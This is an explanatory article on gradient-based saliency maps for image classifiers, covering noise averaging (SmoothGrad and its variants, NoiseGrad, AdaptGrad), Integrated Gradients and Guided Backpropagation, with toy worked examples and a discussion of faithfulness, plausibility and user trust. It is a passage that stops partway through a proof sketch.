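# Combined gradient saliency methods: noise averaging, faithfulness metrics and user trust

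## Gradient saliency maps and three ways to judge them

A saliency map is an image that gives each pixel of an input picture a score for its importance to a model's output. Researchers and engineers use these maps to inspect image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph a label such as "gazelle" using far too much arithmetic to follow by hand. Gradient saliency methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The raw maps tend to look like television static, so many later methods combine several maps into one, most simply by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the same picture. Combined maps usually look cleaner, but it is harder to establish whether they describe the classifier any better, partly because nobody can tell by looking.

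### From pixels to a class score

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. A classifier passes this list through a stack of layers. Most of the early experiments on saliency used convolutional neural networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of a small patch of the layer below, using weights learned in training. Most units then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The last layer gives a score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

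A further step usually converts the scores into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred to use the scores, because a class's probability can rise even when its own score does not, if the scores of other classes fall.

The gradient of the score is a list of partial derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value moves slightly and all the others stay put. Laid out as a picture, that list is the gradient map:

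$$M(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes every entry. At each ReLU, the pass lets the signal through if the unit was active (had a positive input) for this picture and blocks it otherwise.

Simonyan and colleagues reasoned from a linear classifier. Its score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient as the weights. For colour images, they ignored the gradient's sign and kept the largest of the three colour channels' values at each pixel.

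Take a toy classifier with two grey pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let its score be

$$S(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3 - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x_2)$$

The first pixel adds 2 to the score per unit of brightness. The second adds 6 per unit until its brightness reaches 0.5, where the ReLU outputs zero and more brightness adds nothing. For the picture (0.4, 0.2), the score is 2.0 and the gradient map is (2, 6). Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.06, three times the effect of the same change to the first.

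### Why raw maps look speckled

On real photographs, the gradient map is a scatter of bright dots, somewhat denser on the object. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a current textbook, still describes raw maps as noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, the paper that introduced noise averaging, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a few derivatives are so much larger than the rest that the map is almost black unless they are capped. They suggested that the network may really depend on pixels scattered across the image, or that the derivative may be a poor measure of importance.

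Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding. The dispute is over whether the slope at a single point captures what matters to the decision.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, defend something close to the first reading. They trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU was. On three image collections, networks with sharper corners produced more fine-grained gradient maps. They also give a theorem linking fine detail in the gradient to abrupt changes in the network's function. If that is right, the speckle reflects a real property of the model, and a method that removes it describes a smoother function than the one the model computes.

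*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) supports the second reading by proving that taking a gradient amplifies high-frequency features, meaning those that vary over very short distances. For example, the ripple 0.01 sin(100*x*) has slopes as steep as those of sin(*x*), though it changes the score only a hundredth as much. Smilkov and colleagues saw such ripples in practice when they gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The derivatives for a single pixel varied widely along the way, while the label stayed correct throughout.

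In a more direct test, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019, *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*) placed a patch of random pixels over the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy on test images hardly changed, but the gradient maps still highlighted the patch. This shows that not every bright pixel helps the network get the class right. The network may have responded to the patch anyway, since a network can respond to something useless, and Kim and colleagues warned against concluding that all the noise is irrelevant.

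*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) offers a more mechanical explanation. Many convolutional networks contain max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, all of it goes to the position that held the largest value and none goes to the neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Muzellec and colleagues found the same pattern in an untrained network, and much less of it after they replaced max-pooling with layers that average each window. They then removed the fine detail from the gradient and found that what remained predicted how the output would respond to small changes in the input nearly as well as the full gradient did.

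The debate remains unsettled. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model, while *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still attributes the poor scores of gradient methods to pooling. The two camps are closer than they sound because both trace speckle to the architecture, one to the corner in the ReLU and the other to the pooling layer, and both could be right. Their remaining disagreement is partly over whether a sensitivity that appears only over invisibly small steps should count, by definition, as something the model depends on.

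### Saturation, and three repairs

Besides speckle, which marks pixels that a viewer would not expect to matter, gradient maps can suffer from saturation, which hides pixels that clearly do matter. A score saturates in a feature when the feature has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly leaves the score the same and the derivative falls to zero. In the toy classifier, the picture (0.4, 0.9) scores 3.8 and has the gradient map (2, 0). The map shows the second pixel as irrelevant, yet painting it black would lower the score by 3 points, to 0.8.

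A common adjustment multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This gives contributions in units of score, but it doesn't fix saturation, because the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero. Smilkov and colleagues also point out that if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

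Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the way from a neutral picture $x'$, called the baseline and usually all black, to the actual picture $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The path crosses the region where the second pixel still made a difference, so the pixel gets its credit. The scores also add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. With a black baseline, which scores 0 here, the toy classifier gives:

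| | Picture (0.4, 0.2) | Picture (0.4, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Gradient map | (2, 6) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (0.8, 1.2) | (0.8, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.8, 1.2) | (0.8, 3.0) |

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. This layer holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that show where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time, which is then stretched to the size of the image. It shows roughly which regions support the class, but not the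 fine detail within them.

Integrated Gradients is already a combined method, meaning one that builds its map from several others. Maps can be combined in three basic ways. Noise averaging takes the mean of the maps for many noisy copies of one image, and Smilkov and colleagues applied it to both the plain gradient and other gradient methods. Integrating adds up gradients along a path, as above. Multiplying takes two different maps of the same image and keeps what both highlight. For example, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the sharp map from Guided Backpropagation (GBP), which changes the backward pass to let only positive signals through active ReLU units.

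### What "good" can mean

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but the same distinction applies to images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, recall the case of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. For that classifier, a map that outlines the wolf's ears and muzzle would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the snow, and a viewer who did not know the classifier relied on it might well dismiss the map as noise.

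Trust also needs to be split into rated trust, user performance and calibrated trust. Rated trust is how far people say they trust a map, or the model behind it, when asked. User performance is how well they do a task with the map's help, such as guessing which pictures the model will get right. Calibrated trust rises when the model is right or reliable and falls when it is not. Selvaraju and colleagues had calibrated trust in mind when they set out to help users form "appropriate trust". A map that makes people trust a bad model more would raise rated trust but worsen calibration.

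A map can help users perform better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, so their trust is well calibrated and they make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

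### Questionnaires, user tasks and metrics

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, sort the ways of evaluating maps into questionnaires, user tasks and mathematical metrics. Questionnaires collect ratings of trust and satisfaction. They suit opinions, but Kares and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons of saliency maps mostly relied on a single question, which is limited for something with as many aspects as trust. User tasks measure how well people perform after studying the maps, for example when estimating what share of a class the model labels correctly. Mathematical metrics need no participants, so they can be used on thousands of images.

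Of the three ways to judge a saliency map, only metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, and not all of them are. Some measure how stable a map is when the image changes slightly, or how few pixels it highlights. Localization metrics check whether the highlights fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, so their scores depend partly on human expectations. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf is also highlighted. The leaf may have helped the network, but a localization metric would count highlighting it as an error.

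Deletion tests come closer by erasing pixels in order of importance and recording how fast the model's confidence drops. But a photograph with erased pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, so confidence may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish faults in the map from faults in the model or the effects of altering the image.

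Saliency maps are hard to judge because there is no known correct map to compare them with. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* runs several methods on a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labelled "soup bowl". Noise averaging highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper rim of the bowl. Nobody knows which of these the network used. More computing power would not necessarily help, because "importance" has no unique definition even when the function is fully known. For example, if a score equals the smaller of two pixel values, and the pixels are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the first pixel. A rule from economics, which averages over the orders in which the pixels could change, gives each pixel half. The credits add up to the score of 1 under both methods, and Sundararajan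 and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, admit that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two maps is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. The choice matters a good deal in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

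One exception is a purely linear model, whose weights can be read directly. Another is an experiment with a planted feature, such as Kim and colleagues' random patch, where the experimenter knows at least one region that cannot help with the task.

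## Averaging saliency maps over noisy copies of an image

Since a pixel's derivative can swing widely between near-identical images, Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that the average slope in the neighbourhood of an image should mean more than the slope at one point. Nobody can compute that average exactly for an input with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so they estimated it from random samples. Their procedure, SmoothGrad, has three steps:

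1. Make *n* copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Compute the saliency map of each copy for the same class.
3. Average the *n* maps pixel by pixel.

In symbols, with $M$ for the saliency map and $\varepsilon_i$ for the noise in copy $i$:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

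Smilkov and colleagues averaged Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (GBP) maps as well as gradient maps. The theory below covers only the plain gradient. It does not apply to smoothed GBP because GBP does not compute the true gradient of the score.

### Settings, cost and the evidence of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, and on a small network for handwritten digits. They advised setting σ to 10 to 20% of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 51 brightness levels, which makes the copies visibly grainy. The best level varied from image to image. They saw little change in the maps beyond *n* = 50 samples.

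Averaging the plain gradient over fifty noisy copies takes fifty backward passes instead of one, which is usually practical. Methods that are themselves averages need many more passes. Integrated Gradients uses 20 to 300 gradients per map, so averaging fifty maps takes 1,000 to 15,000 passes.

Smilkov and colleagues regarded quantitative evaluation as an unsolved problem, so they judged the maps only by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the averaged maps consistently better at this than gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, especially when the object stood against a plain background. They also checked whether the map for each class highlighted the right object in images containing two, such as a cat and a dog.

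These tests measure plausibility, and a faithful map of the classifier that relied on snow would have failed them. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that averaging removes meaningless local fluctuation, which might also make the maps more faithful, but they allowed that the sharpening might have another cause.

### The gradient of a blurred model

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the usual intuition, which is that noise cancels in the average while the main signal stays. A more exact account is available. Hold the noise vectors fixed and consider the network's average score over the *n* noisy copies. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the gradient of this average score is exactly the SmoothGrad map. As *n* grows, the average score approaches

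$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

and the map approaches $\nabla S_\sigma(x)$. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, set this out formally. $S_\sigma$ is the convolution of the score with a Gaussian, and they prove that the SmoothGrad average is an unbiased estimate of its gradient that converges as the samples accumulate. Swapping the derivative and the average requires a function without jumps, which is no obstacle here, since ReLU networks have corners but no jumps.

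SmoothGrad describes a Gaussian-blurred version of the model, whose score for an image is the mean of the original network's scores for many noisy copies of that image. The method does not blur the picture itself, because it does not mix the scores of neighbouring pixels.

A function with one input shows what this achieves. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(100x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(100x)$$

The function stays within 0.05 of a rising straight line, but its derivative swings between −4 and 6. A gradient map would show a value somewhere in that range, depending on the exact input. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2} = e^{-12.5}$, or about four parts in a million, so the blurred function is almost a straight line with slope 1.

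That is the result for infinitely many samples. The individual derivatives have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the mean of 50 has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or about 0.5. Roughly a third of such averages would fall below 0.5 or above 1.5. Halving the error takes 200 samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the look of the whole picture beyond 50 samples, but the value for any one pixel can still be far from the infinite-sample result.

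### What the blur costs

Averaging gradients over noisy copies can also misstate the original model's sensitivity to its input. For example, a single ReLU with an input of −0.1 is off, so its gradient is 0 and small changes in the input don't alter the output. Noise with σ = 0.5 pushes the input above zero in about 42% of the copies, where the gradient is 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives about 0.42 instead of 0.

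Whether this is an error depends on the size of the change being considered. If the input could easily have been 0.2 higher, 0.42 is more informative than 0. Averaging can also correct a little of the saturation described earlier. For the toy classifier's picture (0.4, 0.9), noise with σ = 0.2, the top of the recommended range, takes the second pixel below 0.5 in about 2% of copies and changes the map from (2, 0) to (2, 0.14). This is still far from the credit that Integrated Gradients assigned, because the noise rarely reaches the region where the pixel matters.

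In a real image, the noisy copies are also not very local. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise in each value is modest, but it adds up, and at σ = 0.15 all 50 samples are far from the original image, nearly all at a Euclidean distance of about 58. SmoothGrad therefore measures how the network responds to grainy pictures, and a network trained on clean ones may respond to them differently.

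### Squares and variances

Two variants keep the noisy copies but change what happens to their maps. For a given pixel, let $g_i$ be the derivative in copy $i$. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the $g_i$. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each one first and then takes the mean. VarGrad takes their variance, that is, the average squared distance from their mean. An elementary identity connects the three:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}} = \Big(\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i}_{\text{SmoothGrad}}\Big)^2 + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(g_i)}_{\text{VarGrad}}$$

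SmoothGrad-Squared thus puts back the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away. Compare a pixel whose slope is always 2 with a pixel that follows the rippled function above:

| | Steady pixel (slope always 2) | Rippled pixel (slope from −4 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 4 | 13.5 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 12.5 |

SmoothGrad ranks the steady pixel higher, while both variants rank the rippled one higher. For a purely linear model, VarGrad is zero everywhere, whatever the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites a theoretical analysis by Seo and colleagues, which found that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives, meaning how the slope changes. In a ReLU network, the slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, so all the variance comes from units that the noise switches.

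Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient. By the identity, the two variants should then produce nearly the same map, and they found that the maps did look alike. Both variants also did far better than plain SmoothGrad in their retraining test, a result they could not explain. The improvement is hard to attribute to noise removal, since the variance makes up most of the score in both variants.

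The same name can refer to different methods in different studies. According to Hooker and colleagues, the SmoothGrad paper never described the squared variant, but the open-source SmoothGrad code used it by default. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) cites Hooker and colleagues for SmoothGrad-Squared but defines it as the square of the SmoothGrad map, which leaves out the variance. This version would give the rippled pixel 1 instead of 13.5, and it ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute values of their SmoothGrad scores.

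### Noise in the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that the recommended 10 to 20% of noise is enough to push images across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, and that the network's accuracy drops significantly as a result. They conjectured that SmoothGrad works not only by smoothing out small fluctuations in the gradient but also partly by collecting gradients from near the boundary, where the function is steepest.

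If so, one could just as well leave the image alone and move the boundary. NoiseGrad does this by multiplying every weight in the network by a random factor close to 1 and averaging the maps of the altered networks:

$$M_{\mathrm{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} M(x;\, W \cdot \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}^2 I)$$

Bykov and colleagues raise the noise level until the network's accuracy has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. A ten-class network that is right 90% of the time has an advantage of 80 points over chance, so they would add noise until its accuracy fell to about 86%. They found ten samples sufficient.

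FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the network's weights, with both noise levels cut in half, and averages the saliency maps over every pairing of a noisy image with an altered network. Ten noisy images and ten altered networks would take 100 backward passes.

To test the methods, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, with the backgrounds spread evenly over the ten digits so that they carried no information about the answer. They then scored the maps in four ways:

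| | Localization (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

FusionGrad improves max-sensitivity the most, cutting it to a fifth. This metric is the largest change in a map within a small neighbourhood of the input, so averaging should reduce it even if the averaged map is no truer to the model. Faithfulness improves by only 0.03 from the gradient map to FusionGrad, while the spread around each average is about 0.15. The localization scores are more persuasive than usual because the background was useless for the task, although Kim and colleagues used a random patch to show that a network can respond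 to something useless.

By the same reasoning as before, a NoiseGrad map is the gradient of the mean score of many copies of the network with slightly perturbed weights. Bykov and colleagues argue that the trained weights are only one of many settings that would fit the training data, and that a sample of such settings gives a broader view of which features are useful for the task. This is a good argument for using NoiseGrad to learn about the task, but a weaker one for using it to explain why a particular network mislabelled a particular photograph.

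### Noise outside the valid range

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that adding noise to an almost white pixel will often make it brighter than white, a value that no photograph contains. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures at the 20% noise level. Every picture was affected, and 12.6% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. Zhou and colleagues blame these invalid values for the speckle that remains in a SmoothGrad map after the map stops changing, at around 50 to 70 samples in their example.

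AdaptGrad gives each pixel value its own noise level, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the valid range. At the recommended setting, the standard deviation σ is that distance divided by about 2.24, which keeps at least 95% of the noisy values within the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 gets a σ of 0.22 and a value of 0.9 gets 0.04. Pure black and pure white get no noise, so a saturated white pixel stays at the point where its derivative may be zero.

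*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a version of SmoothGrad that avoids this fault by keeping the pixel values of each noisy image between 0 and 1. If clipping does this, by replacing any value above 1 with 1, the average is no longer exactly the gradient of a Gaussian-blurred model, but the network receives only valid images.

Zhou and colleagues show examples in which AdaptGrad produces visibly cleaner maps than SmoothGrad. They dismiss NoiseGrad because it takes a lot of computation and does not make the maps look much better. The measures they computed on ImageNet, sparseness and entropy, indicate only how tidy a map is. These measures do not establish that the speckle AdaptGrad removes came from the invalid values, and using smaller noise in many pixels also changes the map in other ways.

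### Steadier maps, further from the gradient

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) give a theoretical analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of averaging. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data can give quite different gradient maps for the same image. Ye and Farnia define a method's stability error as the most its map can change, on average over the randomness of training, when one training example is replaced with another. The method's fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed map and the raw one.

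The proofs set upper limits on the stability error and the fidelity error. The first limit falls as σ rises, while the second rises in proportion to σ and to the square root of the number of pixel values. Because these are only upper limits, the proofs do not by themselves establish that a noisier average is steadier or further from the gradient in any actual network. For ordinary training, they also assume activation functions without sharp corners, which excludes the ReLU.

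In their experiments, Ye and Farnia divided the training data into two non-overlapping halves and trained one network on each, because swapping single examples would have meant retraining a network for each swap. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance between the two networks' maps shrank steadily as σ grew, while the distance between each smoothed map and its own raw map increased.

Part of the first result could be an artefact. Heavy blurring flattens a function and makes its gradient smaller everywhere, and two faint maps are close together even if they highlight different things. Comparing the 500 highest-scoring pixels avoids this problem because it ignores the overall size of the scores. With 15% noise and 100 samples, the share of pixels in either ImageNet network's top 500 that were in both rose from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 60 shared pixels to about 110. The gain is real,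 but most of the top pixels still differ between the two smoothed maps.

The overlap also rose when the two networks had different architectures, including pairs with a Swin Transformer, a newer design that uses convolution differently. A measure of overall visual similarity was less consistent. It fell slightly for Grad-CAM, and for Integrated Gradients when Ye and Farnia compared the Swin Transformer with a modern convolutional network.

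How useful this stability is depends on the purpose. Ye and Farnia mention researchers who used saliency maps to find which part of a retinal photograph is related to anaemia. Those researchers want a finding about eyes that does not depend on which patients were in the training set. Someone debugging one network instead needs a faithful method, which should give different maps for two networks that rely on different pixels. Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ to suit the purpose.

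Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use noisy copies to guarantee that parts of a saliency map will withstand changes to the image, rather than to the training data. They label each pixel in each copy's map by whether it is in the top K%, then compare the labels across copies. If the share of copies that agree on a pixel's label exceeds a threshold τ, they certify that label. With high statistical confidence, it will then stay the same under any change to the image smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. They leave the remaining pixels unlabeled. The procedure works with any saliency method, and they applied it to twelve.

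The guaranteed range is narrow. With σ = 0.15 and a threshold of 75%, it is about 0.10, which allows one pixel value to change by a tenth of its range, or all 150,528 values to change by a fifteenth of a single brightness level. The guarantee covers the result of the vote, not the map of the original image. It certifies that the result is stable, but a method that ignored the network entirely could also produce stable results.

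### Measuring the gap by frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose experiments with rounded ReLUs favoured the view that speckle is real, treat SmoothGrad as a low-pass filter: it keeps the slow variation in the network's function and suppresses the fast. On this view, the method explains a smoother stand-in for the model, $\tilde{f}$, and the "explanation gap" is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

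$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x)\big\|^2\,dx$$

For most saliency methods nobody can write down the stand-in, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a proxy. They computed the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high for fine speckle and low for broad patches, and recorded how far each method moved it from the value for the raw gradient. Averaged over 1,000 images, and in their units, the results for SmoothGrad were:

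| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional ReLU network | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Averaging removed about a quarter of the frequency in the plain network and almost none in the transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. By this measure, both the benefit and the drawback of SmoothGrad may be much smaller on transformers than on the networks Smilkov and colleagues designed it for. Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that their theory may not strictly apply to these other architectures.

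However, the proxy measures only how fine the detail in a map is, not where the highlights fall. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the plain network, even though it can give a large score to a saturated pixel that the gradient map scores at zero. SmoothGrad doesn't need the proxy, because the stand-in is the blurred model and the averaged map estimates its gradient. One can compare the two maps directly, as Ye and Farnia did.

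Both analyses also count any departure from the raw gradient as a loss, which assumes that speckle matters, though this is disputed. In the rippled function, SmoothGrad's value of 1 can differ from the true slope by as much as 5. Yet if *x* rises by 1, the function rises by between 0.9 and 1.1, while extrapolating from the raw slope gives anything from a fall of 4 to a rise of 6. The smoothed value therefore describes the original function better over a step of 1, while the raw slope describes it better over a step of 0.001.

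## Guided Backpropagation and what averaging changes in it

The average of plain gradients over noisy copies of an input is the gradient of a smoothed model. An average of Guided Backpropagation (GBP) maps cannot be interpreted this way because GBP discards part of the gradient during the backward pass. Averaging can reduce noise in the remaining signal, but it cannot restore evidence that is missing from every copy's map.

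### Three ways back through a ReLU

GBP began as a way to visualize single units in a network. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an image classifier without max-pooling layers and wanted to see what its higher layers responded to. The existing tool was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a network in reverse. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how it keeps one unit's activation, sets the rest of the layer to zero, then repeatedly undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU and filters the result until it reaches the pixels. To undo max-pooling, it needs a record of which position in each window held the largest value. The new classifier had no such record, and the deconvnet did not produce recognizable pictures for its higher layers.

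Simonyan and colleagues had already worked out that the deconvnet matches ordinary backpropagation everywhere except at the ReLU. Let $z$ be the unit's input when the network processes the image, and let $R$ be the signal that reaches the unit from above on the way back. The three rules are:

| Rule | Passes $R$ down if | Otherwise passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | $z > 0$ | 0 |
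| Deconvnet | $R > 0$ | 0 |
| GBP | $z > 0$ and $R > 0$ | 0 |

A negative $R$ means that a stronger response from this unit would lower the score. Springenberg and colleagues blocked these negative signals to see what excites a unit, and the resulting pictures were much sharper. Blocking them is sensible for picturing what a unit detects, but harder to defend when the map is supposed to explain a classification, because it drops evidence against the class. They noted that neither GBP nor the deconvnet computes a true gradient.

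A GBP map can still contain negative scores because, after leaving the lowest ReLU, the signal passes through the first layer's weights, some of which are negative.

### A network with two inputs

The effect of the rule is easy to see in a network with two ReLUs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At $x = (2, 1)$, both units are active. The signal reaching the ReLU for $x_1$ is +1, and the signal reaching the ReLU for $x_2$ is −1. Ordinary backpropagation passes both, while GBP blocks the −1. At $x = (-2, 1)$, the unit for $x_1$ is off as well:

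| | $x = (2, 1)$ | $x = (-2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient map | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Deconvnet | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| GBP | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

At (2, 1), lowering $x_2$ to zero would double the score, but GBP gives $x_2$ no importance. At (−2, 1), the GBP map is blank, even though the score still depends on $x_2$.

Averaging the maps at (2, 1) over noise with σ = 0.2 leaves the gradient at (1, −1) and GBP at (1, 0). The value of $x_2$ is five standard deviations above zero, so the noise switches its unit off in only about 3 copies in 10 million. Taking more samples would not change the GBP score for $x_2$, which is exactly zero in every copy because the output weight on $x_2$ is always −1.

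In a deeper network, the signal reaching a unit can be positive in some copies and negative in others. Suppose it is +3 in half of them and −3 in the other half, and the unit is always active. Plain backpropagation gives an average of 0. GBP passes 3 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average is 1.5, and a fluctuation that should cancel appears as evidence for the class.

### Why smoothed GBP is not the gradient of a blurred model

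The blurred-model identity requires maps that are derivatives of the score, and GBP maps are not.

GBP's outputs might still be derivatives of some other function, and with a single hidden layer they are. In the example above, GBP gives exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which is the same network with its negative output weight deleted. Smoothed GBP is then the gradient of a blurred version of that smaller network, so it accurately describes the smaller network rather than the original.

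With a second hidden layer, there may be no such function at all. Take

$$S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

with both inputs positive. The GBP map is (1, 0) wherever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, and (0, 0) wherever it is smaller. Suppose these maps were the slopes of some function, and follow that function around a closed loop:

1. From (1.5, 1) to (2.5, 1), $x_1$ is larger and rises by 1, so the function rises by 1.
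2. From (2.5, 1) to (2.5, 3), only $x_2$ changes. GBP always gives $x_2$ a slope of 0, so the function stays the same.
3. From (2.5, 3) to (1.5, 3), $x_1$ falls by 1, but it is now the smaller input and has a slope of 0.
4. From (1.5, 3) back to (1.5, 1), only $x_2$ changes, so again nothing happens.

The function would have risen by 1 on returning to its starting point, which is impossible. Averaging the maps over noise with σ = 0.2 reduces the discrepancy only from 1 to about 0.99. So smoothed GBP is not, in general, the gradient of any model, blurred or not.

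### How GBP recovers the picture

The two-input example shows what GBP leaves out, but it doesn't explain why GBP maps look so good. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied this question in an untrained network with random weights. A set of filters scanned the image patch by patch, a ReLU followed each filter, and a final layer combined the results into class scores. They proved that with enough filters, the GBP map for any class is approximately the input image.

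The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A filter is active on a patch only if its weights match the patch's pixel values to some degree. The active filters are random, but each of them resembles the patch slightly.
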